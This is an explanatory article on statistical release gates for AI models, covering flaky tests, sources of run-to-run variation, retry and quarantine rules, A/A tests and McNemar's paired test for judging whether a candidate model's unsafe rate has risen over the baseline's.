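# Statistical release gates: deciding from noisy tests whether a new AI model is less safe than the last

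## What a release gate is and the statistics it needs

Companies often replace their AI models, and each time they have to decide whether the new version is safe enough to release. They usually run the old and new versions on the same set of prompts, mark each output as safe or unsafe, and check whether the new version produced more unsafe outputs. The result is hard to interpret because the counts vary by chance. A new version can look less safe when it is not, and a real drop in safety can go undetected.

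A *release gate*, or gate, is a rule the developer sets before testing for deciding from the results whether to release a new version, block it, or gather more evidence. The *baseline* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the version proposed to replace it. The *safety regression suite*, or suite, is the set of prompts or tasks that the developer runs on every version. The *unsafe rate* is the share of outputs marked unsafe.

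Test suites tend to be built from past failures and incidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends this, along with gating changes to prompts, memory and tool permissions as well as to the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a similar approach for an assistant inside a clinical research platform, where a frozen suite runs again whenever the model version, prompt template or document collection changes. The comparison looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leakage of sensitive data, rather than for identical text.

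A gate can block a candidate that has not regressed (a *false alarm*) or release one that has (a *missed regression*). *Regression* here means a true rise in the unsafe rate larger than the *margin*, the rise the developer has decided in advance to accept. The developer cannot observe the true rate and has to infer it from the scores on a finite number of outputs.

### Why one failure no longer settles the matter

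Ordinary software also has release gates, but they are much simpler. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. The same input should always give the same output. Regression tests repeat such checks after every change, and *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests* (2011) explains that a failure means there is an immediate problem, often a new bug. One failure is therefore enough to stop a release. Google ran a certification scheme for its own teams that included the requirement "No releases with broken tests". When the team behind Google's search server made tests compulsory in 2005, emergency fixes fell by half within a year.

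All this depends on the test giving the same result each time. A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing under test has changed, so an engineer can't tell from a failure whether there is a bug. Worse, people who see such failures learn to ignore failures in general. The Google Testing Blog describes developers who dismissed a failing result as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. The standard advice is to move flaky tests out of the main suite and repair them quickly. The top level of Google's scheme required teams to remove nondeterminism altogether.

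The advice to set aside flaky tests doesn't work for language models. The same model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, partly because it picks its words by random sampling, so a developer who followed the advice might have to set aside the whole suite. A "no failures" rule also demands perfection, which would be a problem even without the randomness. If a model gives an unsafe output once in a thousand prompts, it will produce at least one on a suite of 2,000 about 86% of the time. The rule would therefore usually block a release, even of the version already in use.

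A gate that blocks the candidate only if it fails a prompt that the baseline passed can still block most improvements. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) reports an experiment in which five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation classified two sets of online comments as toxic or non-toxic, with each pair of models treated as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% made at least one previously right answer wrong, so this rule would have blocked them. Rerunning the prompts would not have solved the problem, since 63.8% of the lost answers came on items where the model gave the same label in all 20 repeat runs.

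Those models are old and the task was classification, not safe behaviour, so the percentages do not transfer. But it is probably still true that an update changes many individual answers in both directions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, assumes this. It defines a drift statistic, the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome (an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human) from two consecutive versions. A value above zero marks a request that someone should inspect, and is not in itself a failure.

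Ma and colleagues concluded that developers should count a regression only when the score for a group of related prompts, which they call a slice, moves past a threshold. *CASPER* (2026) builds on this proposal by trying to automate the choice of slices. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) contrasts regressions in traditional testing with regressions in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. In traditional testing, a regression is a new output that differs from the old one, which a single run can show. For an agent, it is a drop in the probability of an acceptable output that exceeds a set amount, and showing it takes many runs and a statement of confidence.

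### Judging a rate that moves by chance

A release gate can work without a statement of confidence, and at least one does. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for an in-house marketing assistant. It promotes a new build if five measures meet fixed thresholds, including a pass rate of at least 95% on safety tests. A narrow failure sends the build to engineers for review, and a measure below 70% of its target means rejection. Over 38 runs, the gate flagged two builds for rejection. It compares each measure with its threshold without allowing for chance variation. The suite grew from 59 scenarios to 133, and if all 133 had been safety tests, a build with six failures would have met the safety threshold and one with seven would not. Statistics are needed to judge whether a seventh failure reflects the model or chance in a single run.

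Suppose a developer knows from long experience that the baseline is unsafe on 5% of prompts of a certain kind, and treats that figure as exact. The candidate, run once on each of 100 such prompts, is unsafe on 9. Is it less safe than the baseline?

A *hypothesis test* starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate's true rate is still 5%. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as bad as the one observed. The chance of 9 or more unsafe outputs in 100 at a true rate of 5% is 0.063. The usual cut-off for rejecting the null hypothesis, called the significance level, is a p-value of 0.05 or lower, so the test does not reject and a gate built on it lets the candidate through. The same gate would block a candidate with 10 or more unsafe outputs.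 A candidate whose true rate was still 5% would produce 10 or more by chance 2.8% of the time, which is the gate's false-alarm rate.

The p-value of 0.063 is not the probability that the candidate is unchanged, and a high p-value is not in itself evidence of no change. To judge how much a pass shows, the developer needs to know the test's *power*, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. Suppose the candidate's true rate has doubled to 10%. It then has about a 55% chance of producing 10 or more unsafe outputs in 100, so the gate would release it about 45% of the time. With 400 prompts and a limit of 29, the false alarm rate stays near 3% and the power to detect the same doubling rises above 95%.

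A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 19 of every 20 tests. For 9 unsafe outputs in 100, the 95% interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2% by Wilson's formula, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also applies to unsafe rates measured with one response per prompt. The interval includes the old rate of 5%, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes 15%, three times the old rate. The lack of a significant difference is therefore a poor reason to ship.

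Tests with enough statistical power can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, takes about 100 runs per scenario. Fifty scenarios would take 5,000 runs, and at 5 to 15 dollars for a complex run, one check would cost between 25,000 and 75,000 dollars. He proposes getting more information out of each run and allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the data cannot separate a change from noise. Without that verdict, a gate that blocks only on statistically significant harm gives developers an incentive to test less, because smaller tests are less likely to detect harm.

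### The running example

A developer sets the margin at 1 percentage point, then runs 2,000 prompts once each on the baseline and the candidate. A *grader*, a program (usually another language model) that marks outputs as safe or unsafe, marks 40 of the baseline's outputs unsafe (2.0%) and 52 of the candidate's (2.6%). Because both versions answered the same prompts, the results can be paired by prompt in a table.

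| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline safe** | 1,936 | 24 | 1,960 |
| **Baseline unsafe** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,948 | 52 | 2,000 |

Both versions were unsafe on 28 prompts. The candidate was newly unsafe on 24 others and newly safe on 12. A prompt on which the two versions get different marks is a *flip*, so there were 36 flips.

### The argument that a passed gate supports

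A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Zhou points to AMLAS, a framework for building safety cases for machine-learning components, and counts regression reports among the records that can support such an argument. A natural use of a gate result is to extend the developer's existing argument that the baseline is safe enough to the candidate. The reasoning is that the candidate passed the gate, so it is no less safe than the baseline and is therefore also safe enough. This inference needs five premises.

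1. The suite represents the behaviour that matters.
2. The marks are right.
3. The comparison could have detected a regression of the size that matters.
4. The stated error rates hold for the procedure as the developer actually ran it.
5. The threshold reflects what each kind of error costs.

If all five premises hold, a candidate that passes has probably not regressed, though a gate with a 5% chance of missing a regression will sometimes pass a candidate that has. In practice, any one of the premises can also fail by itself, and a pass looks the same when that happens.

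A test suite is only a sample of the questions a model could be asked. *New Report*, a statistical guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the population is less certain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population. Results from safety suites are even harder to generalize, because prompts collected from past incidents are not a random sample of any population, and no interval computed from them covers incidents that haven't happened yet.

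*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives a warning about the second premise. Its main audit used one language model to label the outputs, its supplementary evaluations used two other models, and it states that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. The 2.0% in the running example is therefore specific to one grader. Using the same grader for both versions helps, but not enough if the grader makes more mistakes on the candidate's style of answer than on the baseline's.

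In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) use an example to show what the third premise is for. They measure quality on a score where higher is better and allow a drop of 0.05. The new model's true score is 0.20 lower, and the measured difference has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.10. A gate that blocks only when it detects harm releases this model with probability 0.56. A gate that releases only when the data rule out a drop beyond 0.05, called a *non-inferiority test*, releases it with probability 0.0008. Both gates use the same data, but the first requires evidence of harm to block a model, while the second requires evidence that any drop is within the allowance to release it. Noise therefore makes the first gate more likely to release a bad model and the second more likely to block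 a good one.

The fourth premise concerns what the developer actually did, not what the protocol describes. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues took 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested every one on the certification data at the 5% level. This procedure released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced that to 3.0%. Each test was valid, but the 5% error rate applied to a single test, not to the whole search. Zhang and colleagues also caution that, even when a gate is run correctly, their error rate describes the procedure over many repetitions. It is not the probability that a given model is harmful, nor a limit on the share of harmful models among those released.

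No statistical method can supply the fifth premise. The usual 5% significance level is a convention, and Maiorano's 95% pass rate was a compromise between quality and speed of deployment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that stricter gates reduce harm but also delay useful updates, so it suggests strict gates for systems whose tools can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read. In the invented case above, the gate had a 3% false alarm rate and missed a doubling of the unsafe rate 45% of the time. A developer could defend those error rates if regressions were very rare, or if blocking a sound candidate did far more damage than releasing an unsafe one.

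## Why the same model gets different safety scores

In the running example, the baseline gave 40 unsafe outputs on 2,000 prompts. If the developer ran it again on the same prompts, the count would probably be different. With another 2,000 prompts, it would probably differ by more. More testing can reduce some of these differences but not others, depending on where they come from.

### Where the variation comes from

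A model's safety score depends partly on which prompts the suite contains, and rerunning the same suite doesn't measure that effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Of 12 topics, requests for copyrighted text had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label. A suite with more copyright requests would therefore make the same model look less safe.

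Random sampling adds variation even when the prompts stay the same. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Larsen ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, using a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws) each time. Depending on the model, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts got more than one label across the five runs.

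At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so its outputs should be identical, but they often aren't. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models Larsen tested, all five responses matched exactly on only 17.6% of prompts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. It describes a test in which a larger Qwen model was sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

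The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The answer to a single request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

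When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. A developer who wants exact repeats also has to keep the hardware the same, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can change the answers.

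Exact repeats are of limited use to a release gate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that fixing the seed or lowering the temperature makes results repeatable only for exactly the same model, and a candidate is a different model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, partly because it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single token and picks the unsafe one 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always picks the safe one, so a test at that setting would miss the unsafe answers that users get at temperature 1.

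AI agents probably vary more from run to run, because each step depends on the steps before it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They then ran different search commands, and only the second run solved the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, runs of one task from the same starting state earned anywhere from 0% to 67.9% of the points.

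An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, under six limits on computing resources. Under the strictest, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its allowance, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. Without limits, they ended 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 points higher. Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain, because extra memory also let agents use methods that would not have fitted before. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

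A crash lowers the score in those tests, but in a safety test it can lower the unsafe rate, because the grader may mark a run safe when the crash stopped the agent before it did anything harmful. Missing results can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 4.6% is more than twice the baseline's unsafe rate in the running example. A gate should therefore count crashed and missing runs separately from safe ones.

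A company that uses another company's model has less control because the provider can change the service without notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so randomness could also explain the result.

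Finally, the grader can give different labels to the same text. Larsen looked at prompts where all five responses at temperature 0 were identical. The grader still gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B, and on 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging repeated labels reduces this noise, but it can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

### More runs or more prompts

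A developer can reduce noise by running each prompt several times or by adding new prompts. Miller gives a formula that shows which works better. If a suite has *n* prompts and the developer runs each one *K* times, then

variance of the unsafe rate = (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

Each prompt has a probability *p* of producing an unsafe output. *B* is the variance of *p* across prompts, and *W* is the average across prompts of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between repeated runs of a single prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Repeating prompts reduces only the *W* part, while adding new prompts reduces both.

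The developer needs at least two runs on the same prompts to estimate *B* and *W*. Suppose the developer in the running example reruns the baseline and again gets 40 unsafe outputs, 28 of them on prompts that also gave unsafe outputs the first time. The chance that a prompt gives an unsafe output both times is *p*², so the share of prompts that did (28 in 2,000, or 0.014) estimates the average of *p*². Subtracting the square of the unsafe rate (0.02² = 0.0004) gives *B* = 0.0136, and subtracting 0.014 from the unsafe rate gives *W* = 0.006. Most of the variation is between prompts, so adding new prompts reduces the noise much more than repeating the old ones.

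| Test plan | Outputs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, one run each | 2,000 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 prompts, ten runs each | 20,000 | 0.27 |
| 20,000 prompts, one run each | 20,000 | 0.10 |

If every prompt instead had the same 2% chance of an unsafe output, *B* would be zero, and ten runs of each prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.10 points, the same as adding 18,000 new prompts would. You can't tell the two situations apart from a single run of each prompt, because the standard error is 0.31 points in both.

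New prompts help this much only if they are independent. A developer learns less from 20 rewordings of one incident than from 20 separate incidents. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger after he accounted for the shared passages.

Repeats help more when the developer only wants to know about the prompts in the suite, such as a list of past incidents. *B* then drops out, and ten runs of each prompt reduce the standard error from 0.17 to 0.05 points. Repeats also help more when two versions answer the same prompts, since much of the difference between prompts cancels out. Wang studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions did. In one comparison on programming tasks, it added about six times as much, and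 averaging 36 answers per task would have cut the standard error by about three-quarters. Those were tests of ability, and the balance may differ on a safety suite where the model almost always refuses.

### What flaky tests have in common with unsafe models

Software engineers have long dealt with flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. The average project had about 1,000 tests and required all of them to pass before a release, so around 15 were likely to fail even if the code was fine. Engineers fixed flaky tests about as fast as new ones appeared. A later analysis on the Google Testing Blog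 found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky.

In a 2014 study, Luo and colleagues at the University of Illinois traced about 45% of flaky tests to timing problems, according to Diffie, a company that sells testing tools. For example, a test might check for a result before the program has finished producing it. In that case the program works, and an engineer can fix the test by making it wait.

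Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) argues that all real tests are flaky to some extent, so engineers should measure how flaky each one is. Its probabilistic flakiness score is the probability that a test fails when it could have passed on the same code under the same conditions. A statistical model estimates this score from the test's recent results, separately from how often something is really broken. A test that fails every time for a week because of a bad configuration still scores close to zero, since it never passes on a retry. Facebook found that even the simplest possible tests scored up to 10% in some of the frameworks it used to test whole products.

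The score is based on the assumption that a failure is a false signal if the test can pass on a retry. This doesn't hold for language models. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, the failures are as real as the passes, and about three in ten users who send that prompt will get an unsafe answer. Engineers can fix a flaky test without changing the product, but the 30% unsafe rate is a property of the model, so fixing the test won't remove it.

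A safety suite can have both problems at once, but the developer can tell them apart by saving the outputs and grading them again. If the same saved output gets different marks, the grader is flaky. If each saved output keeps the same mark but new outputs from the same prompt get different marks, the model's behaviour varies.

### Retry, must-pass and quarantine rules

Google let engineers label a test as flaky, after which it reported a failure only if it failed three times in a row. Applied to a safety suite, this becomes "retry up to three times and accept any pass". A prompt that is unsafe 30% of the time fails only if all three outputs are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The rule therefore lets the prompt through 97.3% of the time. Stricter rules based on three runs pass it less often:

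| True unsafe rate of the prompt | Accept any pass | Accept a majority of passes | Require three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. But a majority label is a lenient standard for safety, since a prompt that gets unsafe responses in 6 of 20 runs is still labeled "safe", and a user who wants the unsafe answer can ask again. Larsen calculated that, for prompts that got at least one fully compliant response, a user would typically need only two attempts to get one.

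Retries also distort comparisons if the developer reruns only failures. Facebook noticed that engineers tend to do this, trusting a pass and retrying a failure. Suppose the developer reruns the 52 prompts on which the candidate was unsafe and counts any that now pass as safe. If 70% are unsafe again, as in the baseline's rerun, the candidate's count falls to about 36, making it look safer than the baseline, which still has 40.

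A must-pass rule blocks a release if the model fails any prompt on a chosen list. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a gate that requires 0% security violations. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing each of 500 must-pass prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A grader that wrongly marks one safe output in a thousand as unsafe would block a model that never fails just as often. Running each prompt three times, with any failure blocking the release, raises the chance of a block to about 78%, so the rule penalizes developers for testing more.

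A developer tired of these false alarms might combine the two rules and allow retries on must-pass prompts. This removes the false alarms but also most of the protection. Suppose a candidate responds unsafely 30% of the time on each of ten of the 500 prompts and is always safe on the others. Without retries, the gate blocks it 97% of the time. With up to three attempts per prompt, the gate blocks it only 24% of the time.

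After a failure, it is better to measure that prompt more carefully. The developer could run it 20 more times and count every new result, leaving out the original failure because it is the reason for the extra runs. A prompt that is unsafe 30% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of giving 20 safe outputs, compared with 98% for a prompt that is unsafe 0.1% of the time. Chishti and colleagues list the number of runs needed as an open question, and the answer depends on the lowest unsafe rate the developer wants to detect.

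The standard advice on flaky tests is to *quarantine* them, which means moving them out of the set that can block a release. Google had a tool that did this automatically and filed a bug report for the developers. Facebook stopped running the flakiest tests on new code changes until their owners fixed them. Micco warned that quarantine could hide real bugs. The risk is greater with language models, because the prompts with unstable results are often the ones on which the model is sometimes unsafe. In the rerun of the baseline, the marks on 24 prompts changed. Removing those prompts would lower the unsafe rate from 2.0% to 1.4% without making the model safer.

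Quarantining unstable prompts could also remove most of a topic. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label, and 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable. A quarantine rule with that cutoff would leave only 12 prompts on copyright, the topic where compliance was highest. Developers should quarantine a prompt only when the test itself is at fault, for example because the software crashes or the grader can't mark the answer consistently. The other unstable prompts should stay in the suite and count towards the unsafe rate.

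### Running the baseline against itself

The calculations above assume that runs are independent and that conditions don't change between them. An *A/A test* checks the gate without relying on those assumptions. The developer tests the baseline twice, treats the second run as the candidate, and records the gate's decision. The model hasn't changed, so every block is a false alarm. Over many repetitions, the share of tests that end in a block is the gate's real false alarm rate.

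In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the success rates of identical agents had a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If a gate compared one run of each version and blocked any candidate that scored at least 2 points lower, it would block an unchanged agent about 17% of the time, or about 22% for the noisiest agent. They calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

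In the running example, the rerun of the baseline is a single A/A test. The model was the same, but 24 prompts got different marks, so many of the 36 flips between the baseline and the candidate could be noise. A gate that blocked any rise in unsafe outputs would block a rerun of the baseline about 46% of the time.

A few A/A tests are not enough to show that a gate works. If the real false alarm rate is 5%, 20 A/A tests have a 36% chance of producing no false alarms. Developers can get more A/A tests from saved results by comparing every pair of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, although these provide less information than 45 separate tests because they share runs.

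The A/A test should also copy the conditions of a real release. If the gate compares a new candidate with baseline scores from last month, the A/A test should compare a fresh run of the baseline with those old scores. Two runs on the same afternoon would not show the effect of changes to the servers, grader or resource limits since last month. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers, though they did not measure the effect. They recommend running tests at several times and on several days.

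An A/A test can't measure missed regressions, so a gate that approved everything would pass it with no false alarms. To check that the gate catches regressions, the developer also needs to run it on a clearly less safe version, such as an older model with a higher unsafe rate.

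## Comparing two versions on the same prompts

In the running example, the candidate gave 52 unsafe outputs and the baseline 40. The totals alone are weak evidence that the extra 12 are due to more than chance, but comparing the two versions prompt by prompt gives stronger evidence from the same data.

### Why the two scores are not independent

The simplest comparison treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts. The standard error is 0.31 percentage points for the baseline's unsafe rate and 0.36 for the candidate's. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.31² + 0.36²), or 0.47 points. The observed rise of 0.6 points is 1.27 standard errors above zero, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 10% of the time.

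But both versions answered the same prompts, and they tend to fail on the same ones. Both were unsafe on 28 prompts, compared with about one if their failures were unrelated. A suite that happens to contain more difficult prompts will raise both scores and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. The calculation above counts this variation in difficulty once for each version, when most of it should cancel out.

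The correct formula subtracts the shared part:

variance of the difference = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance measures how far the two scores move together. In the running example, the marks have a correlation of 0.6, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.47 to 0.30 points. A developer who gave each version its own prompts would need about 2.5 times as many per version to get the same precision. Miller recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, because it requires no extra testing. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the scores of leading models on popular tests. The scores of two versions of one model are probably at least as correlated. The developer needs to save the mark on every prompt, since the correlation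 can't be calculated from the totals.

### McNemar's test

The 28 prompts on which both versions were unsafe add 28 to each total, so they cancel out when the developer subtracts one total from the other. The 1,936 prompts on which both were safe add nothing to either total. The rise of 12 comes entirely from the 36 prompts that flipped, 24 to unsafe and 12 to safe.

Suppose the candidate is no different from the baseline, and both have a probability *p* of an unsafe output on some prompt. The chance that the baseline is safe and the candidate unsafe is (1 − *p*) × *p*, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, whatever the value of *p*. If the prompts are independent of each other, the number of newly unsafe prompts among 36 flips follows a binomial distribution, just as the number of heads in 36 tosses of a fair coin does.

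The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. The exact one-sided version gives the probability of getting at least as many newly unsafe prompts as the developer observed:

p-value = [C(36, 24) + C(36, 25) + … + C(36, 36)] / 2³⁶ = 0.033

C(36, 24) is the number of ways to choose 24 flips out of 36. The p-value of 0.033 is below 0.05, so we reject the assumption that nothing has changed. If 23 prompts had become unsafe and 13 had become safe, the p-value would have been 0.066 and we would not have rejected that assumption.

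The test is one-sided because the gate blocks a release only if the new model is less safe. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, would double the p-value to 0.065, so the developer has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

The flips also give the standard error. If *b* prompts are newly unsafe and *c* newly safe, out of *n*, then

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

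In the running example, the standard error is 0.30 points. Going 1.645 standard errors either way from the estimated rise gives one-sided 95% bounds of about 0.1 and 1.1 points. The true rise is probably above zero, but it could be on either side of the developer's 1-point margin. The test is only for whether there was any rise, not whether it was large enough to matter.

McNemar's original version is an approximation that divides (*b* − *c*)² by *b* + *c* and compares the result with a standard table, in which values above 3.84 are significant at the two-sided 5% level. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) uses this test to rank models by how often they generate malicious output, and finds no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder, with a value of 1.54. The running example gives 4.0, or a one-sided p-value of 0.023.

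The exact version is more cautious than it needs to be, because the number of newly unsafe prompts must be a whole number. With 36 flips the cut-off is 24, so the real false alarm rate is 3.3% instead of 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its p-value here is 0.024. It would also reject at 23 newly unsafe prompts, which raises the false alarm rate to 6.6%, but the average rate over the possible numbers of flips is closer to 5%. A developer who needs a firm limit on false alarms should use the exact version.

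### Detecting small declines

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested this method at Amazon on models modified to run faster. One common modification, *quantisation*, stores a model's numbers with fewer digits and can make its answers worse. The researchers compared modified and original versions of several Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the largest model. These benchmarks measure accuracy, not safety, so a flip here is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

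They first made four changes that should not affect quality: rerunning the same model, switching the software that runs it, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still flipped, but about equally in both directions, and the test flagged none of the four. Here are some of their results, with p-values from a test that combines all the benchmarks:

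| Version tested | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, older processors | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The cache holds intermediate results that the model reuses as it generates text. Storing it in a coarser format lowered the accuracy of Llama 8B by 0.79 points. The standard error of that difference would have been 0.44 points if the two scores had been independent, but pairing the results by prompt reduced it to 0.19. A rule that allowed drops of up to 2 points would have missed the decline. A rule that flagged a model whenever 5% of answers flipped would have caught it, but would also have flagged the 8-bit model, which had almost as many flips and no loss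 of accuracy.

The test also detected what was probably a software bug. A 4-bit version of Llama 70B scored 18% instead of 57%, but the drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same version in other software.

The evidence for the 0.29-point drop is weaker. Kübler and colleagues combined benchmarks in three ways and flagged a version if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. For Llama 70B with the 8-bit cache, the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using three tests at 5% can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though in their simulations it was usually lower. Guaranteeing 5% overall would require a cut-off of 0.017 for each test, and none of the three p-values is that low. The 0.79-point result would easily meet that cut-off.

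The four harmless changes are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. Simulations with 1,000 repetitions for each number of benchmarks give better evidence. In these, each test's false alarm rate was about 5% or below.

### Combining several benchmarks

The three ways of combining benchmarks suit different kinds of decline:

- The *pooled* test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once. It works best when performance falls everywhere. Benchmarks that haven't changed add noise and can hide a decline in one of them.
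- The *max drop* test calculates how far each benchmark's flips depart from an even split, in standard errors, and takes the largest value. It then simulates coin tosses to find out how often chance would produce a value that large. It works best when only one benchmark has declined.
- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. It compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, a standard reference curve. In the simulations its power was between that of the other two.

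A safety suite could use the same methods with topics in place of benchmarks. The pooled test would be better at detecting weaker refusals across topics, and the max drop test would be better at detecting a problem with one topic, such as self-harm. Only the pooled test gives the same result however the developer divides the prompts into topics.

### Repeated runs and scores that are not yes or no

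A developer who runs each prompt several times can't count the extra runs as extra prompts. Suppose the developer in the running example ran both versions ten times on each prompt and got identical marks each time. Adding up the flips would give 240 newly unsafe results and 120 newly safe ones, and a p-value below one in a billion, although the nine extra runs added no information.

Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each prompt and use a *permutation test*. If the two versions are equally good, it doesn't matter which average belongs to which version. For each prompt, the test randomly swaps the two averages or leaves them as they are. It then recalculates the overall difference, and repeats the whole process many times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. They tried the test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,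 a small open model, with 24 runs per question. It did not flag a rerun or the 8-bit cache, but it flagged a version limited to a quarter of its usual text length, which scored 7 points lower.

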